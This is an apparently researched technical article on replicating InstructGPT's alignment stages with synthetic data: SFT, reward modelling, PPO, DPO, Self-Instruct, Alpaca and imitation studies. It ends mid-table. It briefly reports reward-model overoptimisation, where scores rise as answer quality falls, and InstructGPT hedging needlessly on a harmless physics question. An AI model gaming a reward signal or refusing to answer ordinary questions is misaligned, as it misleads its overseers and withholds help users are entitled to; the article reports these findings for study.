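# Replicating InstructGPT's Alignment Steps with Synthetic Data

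## The InstructGPT recipe and the human work it used

InstructGPT is a family of language models that OpenAI made from GPT-3 and described in March 2022. GPT-3 was a base model, meaning it had been trained only to predict text. Such a model continues whatever text it receives and does not reliably follow instructions. Lambert (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, gives the example of a base model that responds to "What is the capital of France?" with more questions, about the capitals of Germany and Italy.

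Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) turned GPT-3 into an assistant in three stages in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*. First, people wrote example answers and GPT-3 learned to imitate them. Next, people ranked answers from the resulting models, and a separate model learned to predict the rankings. Finally, reinforcement learning adjusted the assistant so that its answers scored higher with that separate model. This procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. It closely follows the method that Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) used in *Learning to summarize from human feedback* to train models to summarise Reddit posts. Lambert still treats the InstructGPT version as the canonical recipe, although later recipes use several rounds and other optimisers.

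All this took paid human work, which is slow and expensive. Since 2022, many researchers have tried to replace it with synthetic data (prompts, answers or preference judgements produced by a model). Whether they succeeded depends on what the human workers had contributed.

### The contractors and the prompts

OpenAI hired about 40 contractors through the freelancing site Upwork and the labelling company Scale AI. Its screening test measured, among other things, how often candidates agreed with the researchers on which passages were sensitive and how to rank answers, with a soft cut-off at 75% agreement. The researchers also graded the answers candidates wrote to delicate prompts. After hiring the contractors, the researchers wrote the labelling instructions and settled doubtful cases in a shared chat room. The labels therefore reflect the judgement of OpenAI staff as well as that of the contractors.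 Of the 19 contractors who answered a survey, 22% were Filipino, 22% Bangladeshi and 17% American, and about three quarters were under 35.

Customers who used GPT-3 through OpenAI's programming interface seldom typed plain instructions, because GPT-3 did not follow them well, so the contractors wrote the first prompts. Some were arbitrary tasks, some were an instruction with several example query-and-response pairs (a "few-shot" prompt), and others imitated uses that customers had named when they applied for access. OpenAI trained a first model on this material and released it as a beta in early 2021. Customers then began to type instructions into the Playground, OpenAI's web page for trying out models, and these supplied most of the prompts for the later stages. Ouyang and colleagues used at most 200 prompts from any one user and filtered out personal information. In the reward-model data,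 45.6% of customers' prompts asked the model to generate text, 12.4% were open questions and 11.2% asked for brainstorming. Over 96% of the dataset was in English.

### Supervised fine-tuning on demonstrations

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) trains a base model further on demonstrations, which are prompts paired with full answers for the model to imitate. InstructGPT's SFT training set had 12,725 demonstrations, usually rounded to 13,000. The contractors wrote all of the answers and 11,295 of the prompts, and customers wrote the other 1,430 prompts.

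There were somewhat fewer separate tasks than training examples, because the researchers built several examples from each few-shot instruction by sampling different sets of worked pairs to put before the query. The human-written answers were short, averaging 38 tokens (words or pieces of words) for the contractors' own prompts and 88 for customers' prompts. Including the validation set, they total roughly 620,000 tokens, about the length of several novels.

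For a prompt $x$ and a demonstrated answer $y$, the SFT loss is the negative log-probability that the model $\pi$ assigns to the answer, averaged over the dataset:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{SFT}}(\pi) = -\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\big[\log \pi(y \mid x)\big] = -\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\sum_t \log \pi(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})\Big]$$

The second form shows that the model predicts the answer one token at a time, each from the prompt and the tokens before it. The loss is the same as in ordinary pretraining, with one exception. Lambert explains that in current practice trainers mask the prompt tokens, so that the model learns to produce answers rather than predict users' questions.

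This loss is an imperfect predictor of what people like. Ouyang and colleagues found that it stopped improving on held-out demonstrations after one pass through the data, usually a sign of overfitting, but that more passes kept raising both human ratings and reward-model scores. They trained for 16 passes and chose the final SFT model by reward-model score.

### Rankings and the reward model

The second stage collects preference labels, which are judgements that one answer to a prompt is better than another. This time customers wrote most of the 33,207 training prompts (26,584), and contractors wrote the other 6,623. The contractors ranked answers instead of writing them. The answers came mostly from the SFT models, and in some cases from models that had already been through reinforcement learning.

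For each prompt, a contractor ranked between four and nine answers. A ranking of $K$ answers contains $\binom{K}{2} = K(K-1)/2$ pairwise comparisons, so four answers yield 6 and nine yield 36. This makes ranking an efficient way to gather comparisons. The training prompts yield between 200,000 and 1.2 million pairs in total, minus ties, which the researchers dropped.

The reward model learns from these pairs to give any answer a numerical score. It is itself a language model, with the layer that predicts the next token replaced by one that outputs a single number. Write $r_\theta(x,y)$ for its score, $y_w$ for the preferred answer and $y_l$ for the other. The loss is

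$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{RM}}(\theta) = -\frac{1}{\binom{K}{2}}\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,y_w,y_l)}\Big[\log \sigma\big(r_\theta(x,y_w) - r_\theta(x,y_l)\big)\Big], \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

The function $\sigma$ turns a difference between scores into a probability. This is the Bradley-Terry model of choice, which assumes that each item has a hidden strength and that the odds between two items depend only on the difference in strength. If the reward model scores two answers 1.2 and 0.4, the difference is 0.8, and the predicted chance that a labeller prefers the first answer is $\sigma(0.8) \approx 0.69$. The pair adds $-\log 0.69 \approx 0.37$ to the loss if the labeller did prefer the first answer, and $-\log 0.31 \approx 1.17$ if they chose the second, in which case training pushes the scores towards each other. Scores of 101.2 and 100.4 would give the same probability, so the loss doesn't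 depend on the absolute level of the scores. The researchers set that level by shifting the scores so that the contractors' demonstrations averaged zero.

Each answer in a ranking appears in $K-1$ comparisons, so the comparisons overlap. When the researchers shuffled all pairs into one dataset, the reward model overfitted within a single pass. Keeping all the pairs from a prompt together in one training step prevented this and reduced computation. They used one reward model with 6 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network) for assistants of every size, partly because training a reward model with 175 billion was less stable.

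### Reinforcement learning without new labels

The third stage trains the assistant, now called the policy, to give the preferred kind of answer more often. This step is generally called preference optimisation, and InstructGPT used an algorithm called proximal policy optimisation (PPO). In each cycle, the policy answers a prompt, the reward model scores the answer, and PPO adjusts the policy to make high-scoring answers more likely. Another network, which starts as a copy of the reward model, predicts the score, and the adjustment depends on whether the actual score is above or below that prediction. PPO also limits how far a single update can move the probability of any token.

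The prompts for this stage numbered 31,144, all from customers, and they carried no human labels at all. Nobody wrote an answer to them or compared two. Training ran for 256,000 of these cycles, which means that the policy answered each prompt about eight times and the reward model, never a person, graded every attempt. The human content of the third stage comes from two places: the rankings stored in the reward model, and the customers' choice of what to ask. (The demonstrations still count indirectly, because the policy starts from an SFT model.)

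The full objective, which training maximises, has three parts:

$$\mathbb{E}_{x,\;y\sim\pi(\cdot\mid x)}\Big[\,r_\theta(x,y) - \beta \log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi^{\text{SFT}}(y\mid x)}\Big] + \gamma\,\mathbb{E}_{z\sim D_{\text{pretrain}}}\big[\log \pi(z)\big]$$

The first term is the reward model's score. The term with $\beta$ penalises drift from the SFT model; averaged over answers, the log-ratio is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence between the two models. With InstructGPT's value of $\beta = 0.02$, an answer whose log-probability has risen by 10 since the SFT stage loses 0.2 points of reward. According to Stiennon and colleagues, the penalty keeps the policy from collapsing onto one kind of answer and keeps its answers similar to those the reward model was trained on, for which the scores are meaningful. Without such a penalty, training risks overoptimisation, in which reward-model scores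 keep rising but people like the answers less. Human ratings of InstructGPT were best with $\beta$ at around 0.01 to 0.02, and poor both with no penalty and with $\beta = 2$.

The last term, with $\gamma = 27.8$, adds ordinary text prediction on GPT-3's original training data. Ouyang and colleagues included it because reinforcement learning had worsened the model's performance on some standard language tests, including reading comprehension and translation from French. The term reversed most of these declines, which raising the KL penalty a hundredfold did not fix.

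The labelling instructions seem to have passed some habits on to the final model. When asked what happens if one fires a cannonball at a pumpkin at high speed, InstructGPT replied that nobody could predict it accurately and listed the factors involved. The researchers suspected that such hedging came partly from their instructions to reward epistemic humility, which led labellers to favour cautious answers and the reward model to learn that preference.

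### Direct preference optimisation

Much later work replaces PPO with direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains the policy on preference pairs without a separate reward model. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, derived it from the same objective, minus the pretraining term. That objective has a known best solution for any reward function $r$:

$$\pi^*(y\mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,\exp\!\Big(\frac{r(x,y)}{\beta}\Big)$$

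Here $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the reference model, normally the SFT model, and $Z(x)$ is whatever number makes the probabilities add up to one. The best policy takes the reference model and makes each answer more or less likely according to its reward. Nobody can compute $Z(x)$ in practice, as it is a sum over every possible answer. But one can turn the equation round and write the reward in terms of the policy:

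$$r(x,y) = \beta\log\frac{\pi^*(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)} + \beta\log Z(x)$$

The Bradley-Terry model needs only the difference between the rewards of two answers to the same prompt, and $Z(x)$ is the same for both, so it cancels. Write $s(y) = \log\pi(y\mid x) - \log\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)$ for the amount by which training has raised the log-probability of an answer above its value in the reference model. Putting what remains into the reward-model loss then gives a loss on the policy itself:

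$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}}(\pi) = -\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,y_w,y_l)}\Big[\log\sigma\Big(\beta\,\big[s(y_w) - s(y_l)\big]\Big)\Big]$$

If $\beta = 0.1$ and training has raised the log-probability of the preferred answer by 5 and lowered that of the rejected one by 3, the difference inside $\sigma$ is $0.1 \times (5 + 3) = 0.8$. The policy then implies a 69% probability that the first answer is preferred, as in the earlier example. Pairs that the policy still orders wrongly get the largest weight in each update, and Rafailov and colleagues found that the model could degenerate when they removed this weighting. In their 2023 experiments, on models of up to 6 billion parameters, DPO did as well as PPO or better at summarising, single-turn dialogue and controlling sentiment.

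DPO needs the same human work as the second stage of InstructGPT but does not need the third set of prompts. In its basic form, the policy learns from a fixed set of labeled pairs, and no new answers are scored during training. Flaws in the labels therefore affect the policy directly, without a reward model that might reduce or amplify them.

### How far people agree, and how good the result was

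Two contractors who labelled the same comparison agreed 72.6% of the time, compared with the 50% expected by chance. A second group of labellers, who had produced no training data and had not taken the screening test, agreed with each other 77.3% of the time. Stiennon and colleagues report similar rates for the earlier summarisation project, where researchers agreed with each other 73% of the time and labellers agreed with researchers 77% of the time.

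To test how well reward models predict the choices of people they weren't trained on, Ouyang and colleagues split the labellers into five groups, trained on four and tested on the one left out. The reward models predicted the choices of labellers in the training groups with 72.4% accuracy and those of the left-out group with 69.6%. So the models had mostly learned preferences that the labellers shared, and few that were peculiar to individuals.

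These percentages are the standard for judging any model meant to replace human labellers. No predictor can match every human label when people disagree with each other. If two labellers agree 72.6% of the time, the best attainable accuracy against single human labels is between about 73% and 84%. The limit is 73% if labellers are unanimous on some pairs and evenly split on the rest. It rises to 84% if they split in the same proportion on every pair, because 84% of them must then favour the majority choice for two random labellers to agree 72.6% of the time. A model judge (a model asked to compare or grade answers) that matches a single human label three times in four may therefore be close to the limit. InstructGPT's data doesn't show which case holds, because most comparisons were given to only one contractor each to keep costs down.

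The main test of the finished models was again human preference. Labellers compared answers to prompts from customers whose data had not been used in training. They preferred the 175-billion-parameter InstructGPT to GPT-3 of the same size 85% of the time. They still preferred it 71% of the time when GPT-3 was given a few-shot prefix to help it follow instructions, the best one found by two researchers who each spent an hour searching. Labellers also preferred the 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT to the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3, which is more than a hundred times larger. On tasks such as summarising, where the answer should contain only information from the input, InstructGPT's answers contained made-up information 21% of the time, compared with 41% for GPT-3.

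The prompts were written for InstructGPT models, which might have put GPT-3 at a disadvantage, but the results changed little on prompts that customers had sent to GPT-3. The second group of labellers preferred InstructGPT at about the same rate as the first.

InstructGPT won 73.4% of the time against the 175-billion-parameter SFT model, which had been fine-tuned only on demonstrations, so the rankings added a good deal to what the demonstrations had taught. The researchers also fine-tuned GPT-3 on about a million examples each from FLAN and T0, two large compilations of public language-processing datasets recast as instructions. These versions won only 29.8% and 26.8% of the time against the same SFT model, even though it had been trained on fewer than 13,000 demonstrations. Ouyang and colleagues attribute this to the mix of tasks. Public datasets lean towards classification and question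 answering, which made up about 18% of what customers asked for, while 57% was open-ended writing and brainstorming.

These results are from 2022, and newer models have long since surpassed the base model. They matter now because they show what a fairly small amount of human work achieved.

### What a model can supply instead

The human work in InstructGPT came in three forms, namely prompts, answers and preference labels, and the stages used them in different combinations.

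| Stage | Training prompts | Answers | Preference labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | 11,295 from contractors, 1,430 from customers | Contractors | None |
| Reward model | 6,623 from contractors, 26,584 from customers | Models, 4 to 9 per prompt | Contractors |
| PPO | 31,144 from customers | The policy | None; the reward model scores each answer |

"Synthetic data" can mean a replacement for any of the three. One project may keep real users' prompts and have a model answer them, while another may keep human-written answers and have a model do the ranking. Both use synthetic data, but they replace very different human work. The table also shows that InstructGPT itself was partly synthetic, because models wrote all the answers in its second and third stages.

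The choice of model that supplies the replacement matters just as much. It can be a teacher, usually a stronger model that has already been through alignment training. Training on a teacher's answers or judgements is called distillation. This spares the new project the cost of labelling, but it still depends on earlier human work, because somebody paid for the demonstrations and rankings that shaped the teacher's behaviour. Alternatively, the base model can produce the data itself, guided by a handful of examples or a written rule. Apart from the pretraining text, those examples or that rule are then the only human input. Success with this second approach is much stronger evidence that alignment can do without human labels, but it is also harder to achieve.

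The quality gap is the measured difference in quality between a model trained on synthetic data and a counterpart trained on human data at the same stage. Researchers usually express it through win rates. A model's win rate is the share of comparisons in which a judge prefers its answer to a given opponent's. If the human-data model wins 60% of the time against some fixed opponent and the synthetic-data model wins 55%, the gap is five percentage points. It could be different with another opponent, set of prompts or judge.

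Such a figure measures the effect of the replacement only if everything else is the same. The base model may differ, and so may the prompts, which can matter as much, as the poor results of FLAN and T0 suggest. If a project replaces both customers' prompts with invented ones and human answers with a model's, its results cannot show which change made the difference. Answer length is a less visible confounder. In the summarisation work of Stiennon and colleagues, length differences explained about a third of the gap between the 6.7-billion-parameter model trained on human feedback and the one of the same size trained on demonstrations alone. If a teacher model writes longer answers than contractors do, the model trained on its answers may win for that reason.

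When no suitable SFT model is available for DPO, Rafailov and colleagues make one by training on the preferred answers from the preference pairs. Changing the preference data then changes both the SFT and DPO stages, so one cannot attribute the resulting gap to the labels.

The judge and the judge's instructions also have to stay the same. OpenAI's contractors put helpfulness first when they labelled training data, but truthfulness and harmlessness first in the final evaluations. It also helps if the judge had no part in the labelling, which is why the second group of labellers was a useful check. If one model both labels the synthetic training data and grades the outcome, its grades may favour the system trained on its own labels.

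Human and synthetic data can be compared at equal numbers of examples or at equal spending. Banerjee, Mendes and colleagues (2026) point out in *Human or Synthetic?* that earlier comparisons typically fixed the number of examples, although a human label costs far more than a synthetic one, and they match spending instead. Matching the number of examples tests whether a synthetic example is as good as a human one, while matching spending tests which source gives the better model for the price. Synthetic data can be worse per example and still produce the better model for the same money.

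## How Self-Instruct and Alpaca had a model write the demonstrations

For the first stage of InstructGPT, OpenAI's contractors wrote all of the roughly 12,700 answers and most of the prompts. In *Self-Instruct*, Wang, Kordi and colleagues (2022) had GPT-3, the same base model OpenAI had used, write nearly all of the prompts and answers, starting from 175 tasks written by people. They then fine-tuned GPT-3 on its own output, without using an aligned model as a teacher.

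### The Self-Instruct loop

The 175 seed tasks came from the researchers and their labmates at the University of Washington. Each has an instruction, an answer and, where the task needs one, an input. One task is to write an email turning down a job offer, and another is to list numbers in ascending order. Twenty-five are classification tasks, in which the answer comes from a short list of labels.

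Because GPT-3 only continues text, Wang and colleagues gave it an unfinished list. The prompt began with "Come up with a series of tasks:", followed by eight numbered instructions and a blank "Task 9:". GPT-3 continued the list with new tasks until it reached number 16 or ran out of space. Six of the eight examples came from the seed tasks and two from instructions GPT-3 had written earlier, which kept the lists varied.

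Suppose GPT-3 generates the instruction "Decide whether the following recipe is suitable for vegetarians" (an invented example). The next prompt contains 31 seed instructions, each marked as a classification task or not, and GPT-3 has to say whether the new instruction is a classification task, which it is.

That answer determines how GPT-3 writes the rest of the example. For most tasks, it writes an input and then the answer. For classification, this gave lopsided data. When the task was to detect grammatical errors, for instance, GPT-3 usually wrote sentences without any. So for classification tasks, it writes the label first and then an input to fit. For the recipe task, it might write "Suitable" and then a recipe for lentil soup, followed by "Not suitable" and a recipe for risotto made with chicken stock. The training examples use the normal order, with the instruction and recipe as the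 prompt and the label as the answer.

A new instruction joins the pool only if it differs enough from every instruction already there. The measure is ROUGE-L, which depends on the longest series of words that two texts share in the same order. If that series has $L$ words and the texts have $m$ and $n$, the usual form of the score is

$$\text{ROUGE-L} = \frac{2L}{m+n}$$

and Wang and colleagues required it to be below 0.7. Say the closest existing instruction is "Decide whether the following email is spam". It has seven words, the recipe instruction has nine, and they share five in order, so the score is $10/16 \approx 0.63$. The recipe task enters the pool and can serve as an example in later lists.

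The filter compares only wording. If GPT-3 later proposes the same sentence with "diabetics" in place of "vegetarians", the score is $16/18 \approx 0.89$ and the filter discards it, although the task requires different knowledge. "Can a vegetarian eat this dish?" would pass, although it repeats the old task.

Other rules removed duplicate examples, identical inputs with conflicting answers, answers that merely repeated the input, and instructions that mentioned images or graphs. None of these rules checked whether an answer was correct.

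### The quality of the data and of the model

The loop produced 52,445 instructions. Some had several inputs, so there were 82,439 examples in total. Answers averaged 19 words. Generating the data cost about $600, and fine-tuning GPT-3 on it cost another $338.

One of the researchers checked 200 random instructions, with one example each. They found that 92% of the instructions described a valid task and 79% of the inputs were appropriate, but only 58% of the answers were correct and acceptable. All three were valid in 54% of the examples. GPT-3 was evidently much better at inventing tasks than at doing them. For example, it answered "What is your salary?" with a fragment of Python code.

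Training on this material still raised GPT-3's score from 6.8 to 39.9 on 119 unseen language-processing tasks, measured by ROUGE-L overlap with reference answers on a scale of 0 to 100. OpenAI's text-davinci-001, the InstructGPT model that Wang and colleagues chose for comparison, scored 40.8. Before this training, GPT-3 scored low partly because it produced irrelevant, repetitive text and did not stop where it should have. Even examples with wrong answers can teach a model to address the request and then stop.

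For the human ratings, the researchers wrote 252 new instructions for everyday uses such as email, social media and programming. Two of the researchers graded the answers on a four-point scale without knowing which model had written each one. If the top two grades count as acceptable, the Self-Instruct model's share of acceptable answers was five percentage points lower than text-davinci-001's.

The five-point gap is small for a project that used 175 human-written examples, since InstructGPT's first stage used more than seventy times as many. But OpenAI made text-davinci-001 by supervised fine-tuning, without PPO, so the comparison covers only the first stage. The later text-davinci-002 and text-davinci-003 did better. The comparison also changes both the prompts and the answers, so it can't separate their effects, and its judges had developed the method themselves.

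Adding more data of the same kind barely improved the human ratings after about 16,000 instructions. But when text-davinci-003 rewrote the answers to the same prompts, GPT-3 fine-tuned on the new answers did 10% better than GPT-3 fine-tuned on the originals.

### Alpaca and its aligned teacher

Taori, Gulrajani and colleagues (2023), in *Alpaca*, used text-davinci-003 to write both the 52,000 instructions and their answers, starting from the same 175 seed tasks. The loop could be simpler because this model was already aligned. According to the notes Stanford published with the code, the changes included a new prompt that asked for 20 instructions at once and the removal of the classification step. The student was the 7-billion-parameter version of LLaMA, a base model that Meta had just released. Generating the data cost less than $500, and fine-tuning took three hours on eight graphics processors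 and cost less than $100.

Five student authors then compared Alpaca with its teacher, text-davinci-003, on Self-Instruct's test instructions, without knowing which model wrote each answer. Alpaca won 90 comparisons and lost 89.

This result made Alpaca famous, but it is weak evidence that Alpaca and text-davinci-003 are equally good. With 179 decided comparisons, Alpaca's true win rate could plausibly lie between about 43% and 58%. The judges had built Alpaca, and the test came from the same research group as the seed tasks. Taori and colleagues noted that Alpaca often made things up, even compared with text-davinci-003. For instance, it gave Dar es Salaam as the capital of Tanzania, but the capital has been Dodoma since 1974.

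OpenAI trained Alpaca's teacher, text-davinci-003, with the full InstructGPT method. According to Scale AI's *How Much Better is OpenAI’s Newest GPT-3 Model?*, this training included PPO against a reward model and used human feedback that Scale AI supplied. Alpaca thus distils an InstructGPT model and depends indirectly on its human labels.

The copy received less than those labels contained. LLaMA saw the teacher's finished answers but never the alternatives that people had ranked lower, and no reward model scored its own attempts. Alpaca was the more useful recipe, but Self-Instruct is better evidence that a model can do without human labels. (The ALMoST project, discussed later, tried to match Alpaca without an aligned teacher.)

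### The imitation critique

Other groups soon trained open models on ChatGPT's answers, and some reported that their models nearly matched it. In *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs*, Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues (2023) checked these reports by training their own imitation models. They used base models of 1.5, 7 and 13 billion parameters and between 0.3 million and 150 million tokens of ChatGPT's output. Much of this output came from conversations that users had shared online, in which people wrote the prompts and ChatGPT wrote the answers.

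About 70 crowd workers compared answers from the imitation models and ChatGPT on 255 prompts, without knowing which model wrote which. They rated roughly 70% of the imitation models' answers as good as ChatGPT's or better.

The models did far worse on tests with known answers. Natural Questions is a set of factual questions that people had typed into Google. LLaMA's score on it fell after imitation training, from 17 to 10 for the 7-billion-parameter model and from 20 to 15 for the 13-billion-parameter one. ChatGPT scored 31. Results on general knowledge and coding tests did not improve either, and adding more imitation data made little difference. Results did improve steadily with the size of the base model.

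Gudibande and colleagues attribute the conflict to style. When ChatGPT had used a list, plain LLaMA also used one 13% of the time, and the imitation model trained on the most data did so 81% of the time. ChatGPT itself used a list again in 83% of its second answers. The share of answers with an authoritative tone rose from 57% to 98%. In one example, the imitation model explained a machine-learning algorithm in the same confident, well-organised format as ChatGPT, but the explanation was completely wrong. Crowd workers without specialist knowledge could easily miss such an error.

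Imitating ChatGPT on a narrow task worked better. Gudibande and colleagues had ChatGPT write 6,000 factual questions and answers in the style of Natural Questions, starting from ten real ones. Training on these raised the two LLaMA models' scores to 22 and 27. They concluded that fine-tuning mostly brings out knowledge that a model gained in pretraining. Matching ChatGPT broadly would require a better base model or an enormous and more varied imitation dataset.

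The critique most undermines evaluations like Alpaca's, in which a few people judge which answer looks better. It does less to undermine the idea of replacing human demonstrations, because the experiment included no model trained on human-written answers and so can't show that those would have taught LLaMA more facts. Gudibande and colleagues themselves consider imitation an effective way to avoid expensive annotation when the base model is strong enough. Their imitation models also produced less toxic text as the training data grew, because they learned to decline requests as ChatGPT does.

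### Stronger teachers and larger datasets

A month later, Wang, Ivison and colleagues (2023) made the missing comparison in *How Far Can Camels Go?* They fine-tuned the same 13-billion-parameter LLaMA on a dozen datasets, some written by people and some by models. GPT-4 then compared the resulting models' answers to 805 instructions with those of text-davinci-003. The table below gives seven of the results, along with scores on MMLU (multiple-choice questions from 57 subjects) and a set of school maths problems. People wrote Dolly and Open Assistant from scratch, and ShareGPT consists of conversations that users shared.

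| Training data | Who wrote the answers | Average answer, in tokens | Win rate, % | MMLU | Maths |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | – | 42.3 | 14.5 |
| Self-Instruct | GPT-3 | 29.3 | 5.0 | 30.4 | 11.0 |
| Alpaca | text-davinci-003 | 64.6 | 21.9 | 45.0 | 9.5 |
| Alpaca's prompts, new answers | GPT-4 | 161.8 | 63.1 | 46.9 | 16.5 |
| Dolly | People | 91.3 | 13.7 | 45.6 | 18.0 |
| Open Assistant | People | 212.5 | 58.1 | 43.3 | 15.0 |
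| ShareGPT | Various models | 357.8 | 70.5 | 49.3 | 27.0 |

In the students' comparison, a smaller LLaMA trained on Alpaca's data had matched text-davinci-003. Here, a model trained on that data won only 21.9% of the time, but the judge and most of the instructions were different.

The clearest evidence that a stronger teacher helps comes from two datasets that share Alpaca's prompts. Replacing text-davinci-003's answers with GPT-4's raised the win rate from 21.9% to 63.1%. But the MMLU score rose by only two points, and the new answers were two and a half times as long. Wang, Ivison and colleagues found that GPT-4's verdicts correlated strongly with the number of unique tokens in an answer. GPT-4 was also grading a model trained on its own answers. Much of the increase in win rate could therefore be the effect of style that Gudibande and colleagues had described.

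But training on human-written answers hardly raised MMLU scores either, by about three points for Dolly and one for Open Assistant. Small fine-tuning datasets in general seem to add little knowledge, whoever writes the answers. The Self-Instruct data, with answers written by GPT-3, even lowered LLaMA's score by 12 points, though it had taught GPT-3, a less knowledgeable base model, to follow instructions.

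Training on ShareGPT's longer conversations nearly doubled the maths score, so imitation could raise some abilities even in 2023. The seven-point gain on MMLU is harder to interpret. Wang, Ivison and colleagues gave the test without worked examples, and a base model may score lower in that format than its knowledge allows. Gudibande and colleagues included five worked examples and found no gain from similar data.

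Those models are now outdated, and both the teacher models and the datasets have grown since. Lambert estimates Alpaca's dataset at about 10 million tokens and OpenThoughts 3, a reasoning dataset described in *OpenThoughts* (Guha, Marten and colleagues, 2025), at about 10 billion. The latter is nearly seventy times the largest amount used in the imitation experiments. Lambert thinks synthetic answers have "largely won" in supervised fine-tuning, because strong models now write better answers than most people can provide at scale, except for some of the hardest reasoning problems. This answers the practical worry behind the critique by Gudibande and colleagues. They had roughly predicted it, naming far more imitation data and better base models as the ways to close the gap.

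Some researchers have reported a "capacity gap", in which a small student learns less from a much stronger teacher than from a moderately strong one. *Revisiting the Capacity Gap in Chain-of-Thought Distillation from a Practical Perspective* (2026) reports that the advantages of stronger teachers can outweigh this effect, largely because they make more training data available. It still recommends first checking that distillation improves the student at all. *Strong Teacher Not Needed?* (2026) studied pretraining rather than supervised fine-tuning, and found that weaker teachers can help and that stronger ones do not always produce better students.

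### Planning the prompts first

Most of this progress concerned the answers, but *CoT-Self-Instruct* (Yu, Lanchantin and colleagues, 2025) changed how the model writes prompts. "CoT" stands for chain of thought, in which a model writes out its reasoning before giving a result. The model sees two prompts on related subjects, lists what they have in common, and plans a new prompt of similar quality before writing it, whereas in the original loop it writes a new prompt immediately after seeing some examples.

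A filter then removes weak prompts. A model answers each prompt several times, a reward model scores the answers, and the *lowest* score becomes the prompt's score. The idea is that confused prompts get very bad answers much more often than clear ones. For each pair of examples, Yu and colleagues generated 32 prompts and kept the best, which left 5,000 prompts.

They tested the prompts in preference optimisation, so the experiment replaces a different part of InstructGPT's human work from the demonstrations. The policy was Llama 3.1-8B-Instruct, a model that had already been through alignment training. It wrote 64 answers to each prompt, a reward model chose a preferred and a rejected one, and DPO trained the policy on the pairs. The human prompts for comparison came from WildChat, a collection of real users' conversations with ChatGPT. These are the average win rates on two benchmarks, AlpacaEval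 2 and Arena-Hard, with GPT-4 Turbo and GPT-4o as judges:

| Source of prompts | All prompts | After filtering |
|---|---|---|
| Real users (WildChat) | 46.8 | 50.7 |
| Self-Instruct | 47.4 | 49.1 |
| CoT-Self-Instruct | 53.9 | 54.7 |

The policy scored 27.1 before this training. Plain Self-Instruct prompts were about as good as real users' prompts, and planned ones were better by 7.1 points, or 4.0 when both sets were filtered. Users' prompts gained most from filtering, which Yu and colleagues attribute to noise in human data. Discarding 31 of every 32 planned prompts added only 0.8 points, so most of the gain came from the planning. The planning also had to be thorough. When the instructions asked only for brief reasoning first, the unfiltered average was 46.6, no better than with no reasoning.

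In another test with online DPO, where the policy keeps writing new answers during training, the synthetic prompts led 67.1 to 63.1. Apparently only the synthetic set was filtered in that test, which may explain part of the difference.

This is a fairer test of prompts than Self-Instruct's was, because the policy, the training method and the source of the labels stayed the same. However, the judges were all models, and the human prompts came from people using a chatbot, whereas OpenAI's contractors had written prompts specifically for training. The synthetic prompts also depended on human ones, since the examples shown to the model came from about 4,000 selected WildChat prompts. The experiment therefore supports using a model to add to a set of real prompts, but is weaker evidence that one could do without them.

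For maths and science questions, Yu and colleagues could also filter out wrong answers, which had been the main fault in Self-Instruct's data. A model wrote each question with an answer, then solved the question several more times. They kept a question only if the most common result matched the original answer, which left 2,926 of 5,000. Reinforcement learning on 893 of these questions brought Qwen3-4B-Base, a small base model, to an average of 54.2% on four tests. Training on the same number of questions from s1k, the curated set that had supplied the examples, brought it to 44.6%. These tests have correct answers, so a judge's preference for a particular style cannot explain the difference.

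## The same prompts answered by people and by models

In the 2023 comparison of Dolly, Open Assistant and Alpaca, both the prompts and the writers differed. Schaffelder and Gatt (2025), in *Synthetic Eggs in Many Baskets*, kept the prompts fixed. They had language models answer Dolly's roughly 15,000 prompts, which people had already written and answered. They set a tenth of the prompts aside for testing and used the rest for training.

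The models that wrote the new answers were small (about 7 to 10 billion parameters), medium (70 to 123 billion) or large (mostly 400 billion or more, where the developer has disclosed the figure). Each size had two datasets. In the single-source version, a Llama 3.1 model answered every prompt. In the multi-source version, Llama and three models from other developers each answered a quarter of the prompts.

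Schaffelder and Gatt then fine-tuned the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 model (8B) on the original human dataset and the datasets from small models. They fine-tuned the 70-billion-parameter model (70B) on the human dataset and the datasets from models of all three sizes. They used low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which trains a small set of added parameters and leaves the model's existing ones unchanged.

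Both Llama models were "Instruct" versions, which Meta had already trained with supervised fine-tuning and preference optimisation. The experiment therefore measures how new demonstrations change an assistant that already follows instructions. It does not cleanly replicate InstructGPT's first stage, which began with a base model.

### How the answers differed

The models' answers averaged 243 tokens and the human ones 79. Half of the human answers had 44 tokens or fewer.

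People also varied their wording more within each answer. Schaffelder and Gatt measured this with Self-BLEU, which measures how many short word sequences pieces of text share, and converted the result into a diversity score from 0 to 100. Human answers averaged 89.2 and synthetic ones 79.6. Every model scored below people, from 75.8 for Llama 8B to 86.5 for Gemma 2 9B. Length may explain part of the gap, since a longer answer has more chances to repeat phrases.

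The answers differed much less in meaning. The average distance between two answers, on a scale from 0 to 1, was 0.971 for people and 0.951 for models. This is unsurprising, since everyone answered the same questions.

Vocabulary grew more slowly in the synthetic text than in the human text. Schaffelder and Gatt fitted Heaps' law, $V(n) = K n^{\beta}$, which relates the number of different words $V$ to the length of the text $n$. The exponent $\beta$ was 0.618 for people and between 0.531 and 0.576 for the models. At a million tokens, the fitted curves give about 64,000 different words for people and 43,000 for Llama 8B. Answer length also affects this comparison, because a million tokens hold about 12,700 human answers but only 4,000 of Llama's, and fewer answers cover fewer subjects.

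Perplexity measures how poorly a model predicts a text. A value of 7 means that the model was on average as uncertain about each token as if it were choosing among seven equally likely ones. The median perplexity of Llama 8B was 1.3 on its own answers, 2.6 on those of other small models and 7.0 on human answers. Llama's own answers therefore contain little that it would not generate already. Human answers differ most from what it would generate, so training on them should change it most.

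### What fine-tuning changed

The table shows the results for Llama 8B.

| Who wrote the training answers | Perplexity on human test answers | Lexical diversity of its answers | Quality of its answers (1–5) | Self-preference as a judge |
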